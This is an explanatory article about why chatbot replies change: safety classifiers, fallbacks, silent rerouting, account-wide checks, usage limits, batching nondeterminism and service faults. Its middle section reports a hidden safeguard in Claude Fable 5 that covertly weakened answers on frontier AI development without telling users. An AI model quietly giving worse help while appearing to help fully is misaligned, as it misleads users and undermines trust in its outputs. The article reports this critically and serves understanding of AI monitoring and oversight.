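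The model can also decline a request on its own, without a classifier. According to Anthropic's guide to fallback billing, both cases produce the same stop reason, and the category identifies the classifier responsible for a block. The UK's AI Security Institute explains that in Inspect, its tool for testing models, only a decline by a safety classifier triggers a fallback. A fallback is therefore much better evidence that a classifier fired than a refusal written by the model is.

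An app built by another company may not pass this information on. In *Cli request block does not include a reason*, a user of the programming tool Cursor describes a request to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that was blocked without explanation. The user guessed that the safeguard had mistaken a segfault, a common type of program crash, for a security incident. That may be right, but the user couldn't confirm it from anything on the screen.

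### OpenAI's extra checks

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a new safeguard for Sol and Terra, the two most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models released in July 2026. Classifiers read the model's internal activations while it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the reply while a separate check examines it. The reply then either resumes or stops for good.

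A reply that passes this check looks to the user as if it froze for a moment. Other checks happen before any text appears. According to OpenAI's developer guide to safety checks, the service may hold back the whole reply until it passes a check when a user is potentially violating its policies. If the reply fails, the user gets no text.

OpenAI accepted more false alarms with this release. It reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this can hinder harmless users. On difficult test cases, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology content and 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity content. OpenAI does not report what share of harmless requests the system stopped.

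A block can also outlast the request that caused it. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user describes leaving Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to work overnight on a research task. Codex stopped with a notice about biological research. The user asked it to show whatever part of the answer was allowed, and got the same notice again. The second request may have been blocked because it still included the flagged material, as happens with Claude, but the user could not check this.

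The widest response applied to whole accounts. In an early version of its help article on these checks, OpenAI said that many recent biology or cybersecurity requests that looked risky could lead to extra checks on every request to Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. Activity in Codex could affect ChatGPT, and vice versa. The checks were temporary but had no fixed duration, because new risky activity extended them.

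By the end of July, OpenAI had removed that explanation. The newer version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, still describes delays and blocks but does not mention account-wide checks. The system card, published on 9 July, allows for additional monitoring of an account or a "more restrictive blocking configuration". OpenAI may therefore still use account-wide checks, but users have less information about them than in early July.

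OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets rules for developers who use its most capable models for security work. A customer whose suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold can lose access to the model. Requests then return the error code cyber_policy, and the guide to appeals refers to a seven-day period. A company can send OpenAI an identifier for each of its users so that OpenAI can restrict one person. Without these identifiers, the whole company may lose access because of one user's requests.

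### When a check looks like a busy server

Suppose the museum volunteer shares an account with her son, whose hacking exercises for a college course last week triggered account-wide checks. This week, those checks make each of her captions take several seconds longer than usual to appear. If she tests whether the subject matters by asking for a caption about wildflowers and then one about explosives, both will be slow. She would reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the servers are busy.

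On-screen advice may not correct a user who has mistaken the cause of a delay. During an extra check in Codex, OpenAI displayed the message "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time" and offered a retry with a faster model. Codex has also suggested changing models when the servers were full, as in *Selected Model is at capacity. Please try a different model* (2026). Changing the model can help in both cases. The faster model offered during the check was Luna, which responds faster anyway and did not use this kind of check, so a quicker reply from Luna doesn't show why Sol was slow.

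Through the API, a delay can arrive with no message, and the app may show only a spinning wheel. Comparing accounts is more informative than comparing topics. If a colleague with the same plan sends the same caption request to the same model at the same moment, a busy server should slow both replies, while an account-wide check would slow only the reply to the account being checked. The comparison would need several such pairs because response times vary a good deal anyway.

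An account restriction can also look like a metering error. On its status page, OpenAI described an incident in which Codex users reported that their usage limits were running out too quickly. For some of them, the cause was a fault in the systems that guard against abuse and fraud, which had wrongly restricted their accounts.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting of February 2026

A deliberate safeguard and a fault in it can act at the same time, as they did soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, so it came with new monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, lists several uses for the monitor's results, including "routing some high-risk traffic to less capable models", which it does not name.

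The announcement most developers would have read was vaguer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, warned that safeguards might affect people doing security work while OpenAI calibrated its classifiers. It invited those people to verify their identity but did not mention that Codex might answer with another model.

A week later, a subscriber who had been using Codex since the morning noticed it suddenly become much slower and feel very different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found the name of an older model, GPT-5.2, in the record of a reply from 12 February. The subscriber asked whether others had seen the same in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News. According to a follow-up comment, the problem returned even after identity verification, though it was now easy to notice.

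The replacement model's slowness alone would have been weak evidence of a switch, because another user had complained that the new model was slow too. That user, posting in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, found it about three times slower than the previous Codex model and wondered whether heavy load on launch day was to blame. The logged model name showed that a switch had happened, but not why.

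Some of the affected users had done nothing suspicious. According to users who discussed the episode, a bug had flagged people for cyber abuse by mistake, and OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. But false positives were likely even without a bug, because OpenAI had tuned the monitor to catch as much dangerous activity as possible. The relevant measure is

precision = correct flags / all flags

On OpenAI's test cases, about 63 of every 100 flagged user prompts (37.1% precision) and 76 of every 100 flagged model replies (24.1% precision) did not belong in the dangerous categories.

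OpenAI chose hard cases for this test, including borderline requests, so the figures do not carry over to everyday traffic. Precision there could be higher, because most harmless requests are easy to recognise, or lower, because dangerous ones are rare. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 prompts would include 100 dangerous ones. If the monitor caught 78% of those, as it did in the test, and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would make 78 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, a precision of about 7%.

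When the bug caused a programmer to be flagged by mistake, the switch to GPT-5.2 that followed was still deliberate policy. Fixing the bug would stop the flags it caused, but the rerouting policy and ordinary false positives would remain. Users who saw the problem disappear after a fix could therefore conclude that it had only been a bug, and miss that OpenAI was still rerouting other people on purpose.

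Notices came after the complaints. A post in the same OpenAI forum discussion repeats a message, apparently from the company, about plans to notify Codex users when these checks rerouted them. According to the file history of *codex-protocol*, programmers added a notice named model/rerouted to the Codex software on 17 February. The summary of that change, *Feat*, describes the notice as general enough for other purposes, including capacity planning. A user who saw it could therefore learn that the model had changed without knowing whether a safeguard was the reason.

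A later case shows the same limit. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, users who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol report that the data accompanying their replies listed a smaller model, GPT-5.5-mini. A fix helped some of them, but nobody in the discussion established the cause. It could have been a safeguard, a routing fault or a wrong label on a reply from the right model.

### Sensitive chats and ended conversations

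A switch does not always lead to a weaker model. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models take longer to reply, and OpenAI considered them better at following its safety guidelines. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said later that month that the routing worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

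So a person who mentioned a recent bereavement while planning a holiday could get one slow, careful reply before the tone returns to normal. This effect is much shorter than Claude's fallback, which lasts until the user changes the model in the picker. It is also easier to mistake for chance, because it may affect only one reply.

Claude can also end a conversation. Anthropic introduced this feature in August 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, for extreme cases of users repeatedly making harmful or abusive requests. Claude was to use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation had failed, or when the user asked it to. Anthropic told Claude not to use it when someone might be at risk of harming themselves or others. The company presented the feature mainly as an experiment in protecting the model's possible welfare, though the trigger is what has happened in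 the conversation so far.

Claude can end a conversation itself, without needing a separate classifier. The user can't send more messages in that conversation, but can immediately start a new one or return to an earlier message and continue from there. Claude's apps have also cut off conversations that grew too long, so a closed chat is not proof of misconduct. The reason is usually clear from the last few turns, because Claude should have tried to change the subject before choosing to end the conversation.

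None of these responses explains the volunteer's three-line caption well. A fallback in Claude's apps would have shown a notice, and explosives are not among Anthropic's listed topics for a fallback. One of OpenAI's extra checks could have delayed or blocked the reply, but would not have shortened it. Switching to a reasoning model could have changed the tone, but a question about quarrying shows no sign of distress.

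| Response | Trigger | Scope | Duration | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude fallback | Flagged text in anything the model reads | One conversation | Until the user switches back; may recur while the text remains | Notice, label on the reply, model picker |
| Claude API block | Flagged text, with no fallback set up | One request | May recur while the text remains | Stop reason and category, if the app shows them |
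| OpenAI extra check | Risky content in a request or reply | One request | Until the check ends | A pause or a missing reply, sometimes with a message |
| OpenAI account-wide checks, as described in early July 2026 | Many recent risky requests | Every request to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Temporary; new risky activity extends it | Delays on unrelated subjects |
| OpenAI API cybersecurity restriction | Repeated suspicious activity | One end user or a whole organisation | Seven days, unless an appeal succeeds | Error code |
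| GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting, February 2026 | Suspected cybersecurity risk, or a mistaken flag | Some Codex traffic | Not published | At first the logged model name; later a notice |
| ChatGPT routing of sensitive chats, 2025 | Signs of acute distress | One message at a time | Temporary | A slower reply; the model's name on request |
| Claude ending a chat | Persistent abuse, or the user's own request | One conversation | Permanent for that thread | No further messages possible |

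## Safeguards hidden from the user: the Claude Fable 5 case

A switch to another model leaves a trace, even if only a name in a log. But in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened some replies without giving the user any sign. Researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic replaced the safeguard within days.

The safeguard applied to frontier model development, meaning work on building the most capable language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (for the first and largest stage of training), distributed training infrastructure (which spreads training over many machines) and the design of machine-learning chips. Anthropic has since rewritten this part of the model's system card, a document about its abilities and safety, but Willison (2026) quotes the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Users would get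 no notice and no fallback, and Fable 5 itself would answer, but less effectively than it could. Anthropic named three methods for this: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

### Three ways to weaken a reply

Prompt modification changes the text the model reads, for instance by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. The user still sees the original message, while the model answers the altered one.

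A steering vector is a list of numbers that a service adds to a model's activations while the model generates a reply, to push the reply towards or away from some trait. Lu and colleagues used this technique to push models away from the assistant end of their axis.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and leaves the rest unchanged. A service can store the trained weights as an add-on and apply them only to flagged requests, to make the same model worse at one subject.

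In the formula for a reply, prompt modification alters the insertions, and the other two methods alter the model without changing its label. Anthropic gave the three as examples and did not specify which it used. Anthropic's amended *System Card* (2026) describes the original safeguard only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which could cover any of them. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic reports that the version it launched did not increase apparent distress, but gives no figure for reasoning failures. A user who saw such failures could easily have blamed drift or a software fault.

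Anthropic also did not say whether earlier turns could trigger the safeguard, or whether its effect continued after the flagged request. If the safeguard evaluated each request alone, it was not adaptive moderation in the strict sense. But a user whose session moved from ordinary programming to training infrastructure could still have seen the quality of responses drop partway through.

### A small share of traffic

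Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If traffic means requests, that is 3 in every 10,000, which is hard to detect from outside.

The average hides how often a few customers would meet the safeguard. Suppose that all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and that these sent a share s of all requests. The rate among them would be

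rate = 0.0003 / s

If they were average customers and sent 0.1% of all requests, the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times as many, it would affect 3%.

### From launch to reversal

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. In its announcement, the company described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train another), and promised to tell users about each fallback. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) listed the same subjects. Users could learn about the hidden safeguard only from one passage in a 319-page system card.

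Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers found the policy within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, imagined a model that helps with Alzheimer's research but becomes "a bit dumb" at the AI part of the work. Anthropic had said most coding would be unaffected, so the policy probably didn't target medical researchers, but they would have had no way to check.

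On 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible that week. Flagged requests would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic amended the system card on 11 June. The next day it suspended access to Fable 5 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July, according to a system prompt quoted by Willison (2026). The hidden version therefore ran for only a few days, too short for outsiders to learn much about its effects.

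News reports disagree on some details. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* describes the hidden safeguard as something Anthropic "had planned", but the amended card refers to the version "we launched". Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says researchers noticed the model quietly rerouting requests to a weaker one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also describes a switch to a less capable model. The original card ruled out any such switch, so a user who checked the model's name would have found nothing wrong. The other accounts trace the discovery to the card, not to suspicious replies.

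### Anthropic's case for hiding it

Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting these requests and for hiding the restriction. It restricted them to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. After the criticism, it also cited national security, giving the example of adversaries using Claude to optimise their own chips. Critics disputed these reasons too, including Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, who objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. His objection applies equally to a visible restriction.

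Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

A notice helps someone who wants to get past a safeguard, because it reveals which requests trigger it. Without the notice, that person still gets feedback, but it is slower and less certain. For example, engineers can run the code that a model writes and see how well it performs. Large AI developers are the best equipped to do this and were also the most likely targets, so secrecy may have worked least well against them.

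Robustness can also make a safeguard less precise. If people can reword a request until it just escapes detection, the developer has to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Consistent with this, Anthropic warned when it announced the visible version that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The claim about time is weaker, since Anthropic announced a visible replacement one day after launch. In the amended card, Anthropic says it prioritized the robustness and coverage of Fable 5's classifiers to launch sooner, and would improve their precision afterwards. So a visible safeguard could also be quick to release, but with more false positives. The higher false positive rate did not have to be permanent, because by September Anthropic counted frontier model development among the classifier categories with the lowest rates.

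There is little public evidence on how precise the hidden version was. If 0.03% of requests were flagged, as estimated, then at most 3 in 10,000 were wrongly flagged, but we can't tell from that estimate what share of the flags were wrong. Anthropic announced that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no visible fallback, which suggests that the visible safeguards acted far more often. But those safeguards covered several other subjects, and a session can contain many requests.

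Even if the hidden version did flag fewer harmless requests, that alone would not make it better for users. It does less harm overall only if

Fₕ × cₕ + D < Fᵥ × cᵥ

where Fₕ and Fᵥ are the numbers of harmless requests flagged by the hidden and the visible version, cₕ and cᵥ are the average harm from each of those flags, and D is the cost of doubt among everyone else. Suppose the visible version wrongly flags 30 requests at a cost of 1 unit each, and the hidden version wrongly flags 3 at a cost of 5. Ignoring doubt, the hidden version does half as much harm, 15 units against 30. If 1,000 other users each lose 0.02 units to extra checking, D is 20, and the hidden version comes out worse.

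### Spoiled answers and spoiled research

A hidden flag may do more harm than a visible one, mainly because the user could rely on the answer. After a fallback, an engineer knows that Opus 4.8 wrote the plan for her training system, and can check it more carefully or ask someone else. If the intervention is hidden, she may spend a week building on a plan that is worse than it looks. She would also have paid Fable 5's price, twice that of the Opus models.

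How bad this would be depends on what "limit effectiveness" meant in practice. A vague answer would waste some time, but a plausible answer with a planted error could ruin a project. Anthropic did not specify which kind users would get. Willison feared that the model would silently corrupt its replies. Nothing in Anthropic's description shows that it planted errors, but the description didn't rule them out either.

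For researchers, the problem extends to every result that depends on the model. Anthropic's own tests show how much a safeguard can distort a score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a visible safeguard refused and Opus 4.8 finished the task. If the two models did equally well in the other trials, the affected ones scored about

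3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 18 points

lower on average. Anthropic could report this because each fallback left a record. With a hidden safeguard, an outside tester would have seen only the lower score and might have concluded that the model was worse at programming.

A visible safeguard does not fully solve this. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers of Fable 5 also encountered refusals and fallbacks. Claude Code recorded the fallbacks in a separate log event, so a test program that reads only the replies could miss them, but a careful tester can find the record and exclude those runs.

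Hidden limits also interfere with research on AI safety. In the same system card, Anthropic assesses the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, might undermine research at other AI companies. The hidden safeguard would also have made the model give other developers deliberately weak help. An outside researcher who noticed this could not have told whether the model or Anthropic was responsible.

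### No appeal, and doubt about every bad answer

Users cannot appeal a flag they don't know about. Someone with a harmless project might complain that Fable 5 was bad at distributed computing, but would have no reason to ask for a review of a safety decision. This also weakens Anthropic's claim of very few false positives, because companies normally learn about such mistakes partly from the users affected. Here those users could not report them, so Anthropic would have had to find its errors by reviewing flagged requests itself.

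Doubt spreads much further than the safeguard. Suppose that 5% of ordinary replies are poor for other reasons, and that every reply the safeguard alters is poor. For a request picked at random from all traffic, the chance that the safeguard caused a poor reply is

0.0003 / (0.0003 + 0.9997 × 0.05) ≈ 0.6%

In an organisation where the safeguard alters 30% of replies, the chance is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 90%

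So most users would have been wrong to blame the safeguard for a poor answer, but a few would usually have been right. Without a notice, someone who works near the restricted subject cannot tell which group they are in.

The doubt also continued after the hidden safeguard ended. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the researcher Nathan Lambert had asked why Anthropic did not use a classifier to downgrade requests about AI research, as it did for other subjects. When Anthropic adopted that solution, Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust. The June episode probably made November's accusations of sabotage easier to believe.

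### A published policy with hidden uses

Anthropic hid each use of the safeguard but published the policy, including its targets, possible methods and expected scale. This is a real defence against the charge that it kept the whole practice secret. Critics could quote the passage on launch day and get the policy changed within days, which they could hardly have done by studying replies. Publishing the policy also let many users see that the safeguard did not apply to them. For example, the museum volunteer's captions have nothing to do with training language models, so the safeguard could not reasonably explain a poor caption.

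Publication helps the people whose requests came close to the restricted subjects much less. They could learn that Anthropic might weaken an answer, but not whether it had weakened theirs. Patients in a placebo-controlled drug trial also don't know which treatment they are getting, but they agree to this beforehand and can usually find out afterwards. Fable 5's users were not asked beforehand or told afterwards. Many would not have known about the policy, because the launch announcement promised notices for the other safeguards and most people do not read a system card before using a chatbot.

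Anthropic now promises that "all fallbacks are transparent". That promise would not cover a steering vector or an altered prompt, because neither is a fallback.

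## Usage limits, server load and software faults

Software faults, busy servers and usage limits can affect far more people than a narrow safeguard does. Anthropic estimated that its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 would affect 0.03% of traffic. A software fault in August 2025 affected 16% of requests to another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4, in the worst hour.

### What a usage limit counts

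A usage limit caps how much one account can use a service in a given period. The simplest kind counts messages. In June 2026, OpenAI let some ChatGPT subscribers send up to 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours. Many newer limits measure computing work instead. Google switched its Gemini apps to such a system in May 2026, and chat length is one of the factors it counts.

Most of Claude's paid plans have two usage limits, one for the five hours after the user's first message and one for a week. How much usage a conversation consumes depends on its length and complexity, the features in use, the model and its effort level. Anthropic adds up usage from the website, the desktop app and Claude Code. The number of messages a user gets can therefore vary a great deal. For standard business seats, OpenAI estimates that a five-hour allowance covers between 15 and 150 messages to GPT-6 Sol, depending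 on the task.

Long chats use up these allowances quickly because the model rereads the whole history at every turn. Suppose that each of the museum volunteer's messages has 100 tokens and each reply has 300. Over N turns, the model reads

tokens read = 400 × N(N − 1) / 2 + 100 × N

For 60 turns this comes to 714,000 tokens, although the conversation contains only 24,000. The first 30 turns account for 177,000 of them and the last 30 for 537,000, about three times as many. Three separate chats of 20 turns each would have needed 234,000 in total.

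Services reduce this repeated processing by caching, which means storing the results for earlier text and reusing them. Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices* explains that caching makes some reused content count less towards a user's limits. If all the history counted at a tenth of the normal rate, the volunteer's 60 turns would count as about 77,000 tokens. But Anthropic deletes cached text after a period of inactivity. If she went to lunch after turn 40, the 16,000 tokens of history sent with her next message could count in full instead of as 1,600, and her allowance would drop sharply after a single short question.

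The rate can also depend on the time of day. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in March that Claude's five-hour limits had begun to run out faster between 5 and 11 am Pacific time on weekdays, while the weekly limits stayed the same. An Anthropic employee said about 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. Those hours are usually 1 to 7 pm in London, so a volunteer at a British museum could have run out of messages on a Tuesday afternoon but not on a Saturday after doing the same work.

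Companies often change their usage limits. OpenAI dropped the five-hour limits on two work tools, ChatGPT Work and Codex, after releasing GPT-5.6. In August it restored them for Plus subscribers to manage its computing resources, according to Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026). A user who suddenly gets less from the same subscription may be affected by a changed limit.

### What happens at the limit

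Depending on the service, the user has to stop, pay more or continue with a different model:

| Service | When the allowance runs out |
|---|---|
| Claude, most paid plans | The user waits, upgrades or pays for extra usage |
| Claude Fable models, higher plans | After half the weekly limit, the user pays extra or chooses another Claude model |
| ChatGPT, higher thinking levels | ChatGPT may continue with another available model |
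| GPT-6 Pro on the $200 ChatGPT plan | ChatGPT switches to GPT-5.6 at medium thinking |
| Gemini | Google switches the user to a smaller model |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* gives the Fable rule, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* gives the ChatGPT rules. ARY News' *How Google Gemini new compute limits affect heavy AI users* describes Google's switch to a smaller model. According to heise online's *Google loosens usage limits for Gemini models after user feedback*, Gemini otherwise remembers the model a user has chosen. A change the user did not make is therefore a sign of a limit.

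An automatic switch to a weaker model is the easiest of these outcomes to mistake for a safeguard. The weaker model could write the volunteer a shorter caption and overlook the opening date from turn 8, as might also happen after a flag. These changes would be artifacts, because the limit exists to share out computing power. They would also affect her next caption about wildflowers, and would end when her allowance reset.

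OpenAI tells users that running out of an allowance does not by itself mean that it has restricted their account. It also says that ChatGPT notifies users of temporary restrictions for suspected misuse. The distinction was less clear in June 2026, when the limits for free users could vary with system conditions and with guardrails against abuse. A free user who was cut off early could not have told which was responsible.

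### How a busy server changes the words

Server load can change what a model writes as well as how fast it writes. A graphics processor is most efficient when it works on many requests at once, so a service groups requests from different users into a batch. Batches are usually bigger when more people are online.

The size of the batch matters because computers round numbers. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits:

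(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

In the first line, the computer rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice, and both fours disappear. In the second, it adds the fours first to get 8, then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real processors keep many more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

A model calculates its score for each possible next token from long sums. To keep the whole processor busy, the software can split a sum into pieces, add up each piece separately and then combine the results. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software chooses how to split the work according to the size of the batch, and credits this account to researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, who published it in September 2025. Other users' requests affect a reply only by changing the order in which the processor adds up its numbers, not through their content.

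Developers often put the variation down to rounding and parallel processing in general. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, call that explanation incomplete. The common routines for running a model give the same result every time for a batch of the same shape, but the batch varies, and the user can neither see nor control it. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from real code, in which the batch size determines how many pieces the attention calculation is split into.

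The resulting differences are tiny and usually change nothing. But suppose the first word of a full answer scores 2.00001 and the first word of a warning scores 2.00000. At temperature zero the model should pick the full answer, yet a rounding difference in the fifth decimal place can put the warning ahead. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, published in November 2026, still describes this problem as a feature of ordinary services.

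Gond and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then repeated them with six new requests arriving every second. Each reply had 512 tokens. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some replies matched to the end. But once one token differed, the two versions soon had almost nothing in common.

A service could prevent this by always adding numbers in the same order, but that makes it slower. In one test with 11 simultaneous requests, the server produced 931 tokens per second normally and about 415 in a mode that guaranteed identical output. All 11 requests slowed down, although only one needed the guarantee.

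### Different replies and worse replies

A rounding difference can change which token the model chooses only when it scores two tokens almost equally. Some of these changes will improve the reply and others will harm it, and there is no reason to expect more of one than the other, so rounding differences don't explain why an assistant would get worse at busy times.

Reusing cached history also changes the order in which a service adds numbers, compared with processing the history from scratch. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this effect by running small open models on 80 multi-turn tasks with software tools, sending one request at a time so that batching could not affect the results. Repeated runs all matched exactly with caching off. With caching on, Qwen2.5-7B took a different course in 37% of the tasks, and a compressed version that stored its weights less precisely did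 so in 83%.

The researchers also gave the models school mathematics problems, whose answers they could check. Caching turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. These were single questions, so the result doesn't rule out a loss of quality in long conversations, where one changed word can affect many later steps. But it shows that replies can vary a lot without getting worse on average.

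For users of a chat app, the effect is also small compared with the randomness the service deliberately adds. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts to GPT-4o-mini 20 or 30 times each. At temperature zero, the number of different replies was 24% of the number of runs, compared with the 3% to 5% that identical replies would have given. At a temperature of 0.7, it was 99%. Nicholson compared only the wording, so many of these replies may have meant the same thing.

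A real drop in quality at busy times would need another cause. For example, a company might shorten the text the model reads or send some requests to a compressed version of the model.

### Do replies get worse at certain hours?

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such a pattern by repeatedly asking one snapshot of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice question from the German Physics Olympiad, about how long two batteries can power two light bulbs. A program sent the question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, 6,930 times in all, and scored each answer from 0 to 1.

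The score averaged 0.632 and did not trend up or down over the three months. The researchers then looked for rhythms using Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular waves. They found six that passed their significance test, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. Together, these rhythms accounted for 20.3% of the variance and could move the score by 0.139 from peak to trough, or about 14 points out of 100.

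There was no peak at 24 hours, but Tschisgale and Wulff had a reason not to expect one. If the daily rhythm differs between weekdays and weekends, the analysis should show waves at frequencies of

1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 cycles per day

which correspond to periods of 21 and 28 hours. They found one wave at 21.0 hours, a close match, and one at 30.9 hours, a poorer one.

The evidence for these rhythms is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The 20.3% refers to the variance of ten-answer averages, and even these averages vary by chance. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so chance alone should give the averages a variance of about

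0.260² / 10 ≈ 0.0068

The actual variance, calculated from the strengths the researchers report for the six waves, was about 0.0069. Chance therefore accounts for nearly all of it, leaving little for a real rhythm of the reported size to explain.

The significance test was also lenient. It checked 87 frequencies separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about four should have passed even if there were no rhythms, and six passed. Because the analysis selected the strongest waves, their combined share of the variance would look large even in random data.

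Even if the rhythms are real, their cause is unknown. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that OpenAI may use methods that need less computing power when its servers are busy, but they present this as a hypothesis and did not measure server load. They propose running the same test on a model on a private computer, where any rhythm caused by shared servers should disappear.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested more models on more varied tasks over a shorter period, the second half of August 2026. The benchmark has about 100 everyday questions, such as naming a bird in a photo or finding a route on a transit map. Scores moved up and down from day to day, enough to change the order of the leading models, but no model got steadily better or worse.

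Chance could explain much of this too, because each model had only one try at each question. With 100 questions and an average score of 73%, chance alone can give daily scores a standard deviation of up to 4.4 points. The two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, averaged 73% and 72%, so they would often swap places even if neither model changed. The tests also ran at 2 am Eastern time every day, so they could not show whether replies are worse at busy hours.

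An earlier trial in July shows how easily a company's announcement can seem to explain a random change. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July and did slightly worse the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had altered the model since its release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the alteration may have caused the drop, but a score often falls after an unusually good day, and OpenAI described the alteration as an improvement. Still, the announcement shows that a model can change while its name stays the same.

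Neither study supports the common complaint that models slowly get worse after release, although both cover short periods (three months and two weeks). They also give the volunteer little reason to blame the time of day for a single odd caption, because even if all six of the GPT-4o rhythms were real, they would account for only about 2% of the variance between single answers.

### Three overlapping faults in 2025

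Software faults are a better documented cause of sudden decline. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three separate faults had affected Claude during the previous weeks. InfoQ (2025) summarised them:

| Fault | Affected models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in routing requests according to context window | Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| A wrong server setting that corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August for the Opus models; until 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
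| A compiler error in the step that selects the most likely tokens | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, and it said that each of the faults produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates". Two people using the same model on the same day could therefore have given quite different but accurate accounts of how it behaved.

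A 16% misrouting rate can also look like erratic behaviour by the model. If the service had routed every request independently during that hour, a user who sent ten messages would have had an 83% chance of at least one misrouted request, but most of the ten replies would still have been normal. Resending a message would usually not have reproduced a strange reply. Because the fault was in routing, the subject of the message should have made no difference.

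### The Claude Code faults of 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 also had three causes, and again they overlapped. Anthropic found that they affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork (an assistant for office work), but not the API:

| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March – 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
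| Old reasoning deleted at every turn after an idle hour | 26 March – 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 – 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change, which lowered the default effort from high to medium, was deliberate. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made the models slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The company explained the change in a message in the product, and users could switch back to high effort. After complaints, it made the setting more prominent, but most people kept the default. Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly weaker answers to save users time, although its statement that it never intentionally degrades its models may be true of the models themselves.

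The second change deleted old reasoning at every turn instead of once. Claude normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation history so that it can see later why it made an edit. Anthropic set the deletion to happen after an hour's pause because the cached history would usually be gone by then, and the service would have to reprocess everything anyway.

After one such pause, every later request in the session made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent another message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning for its current task.

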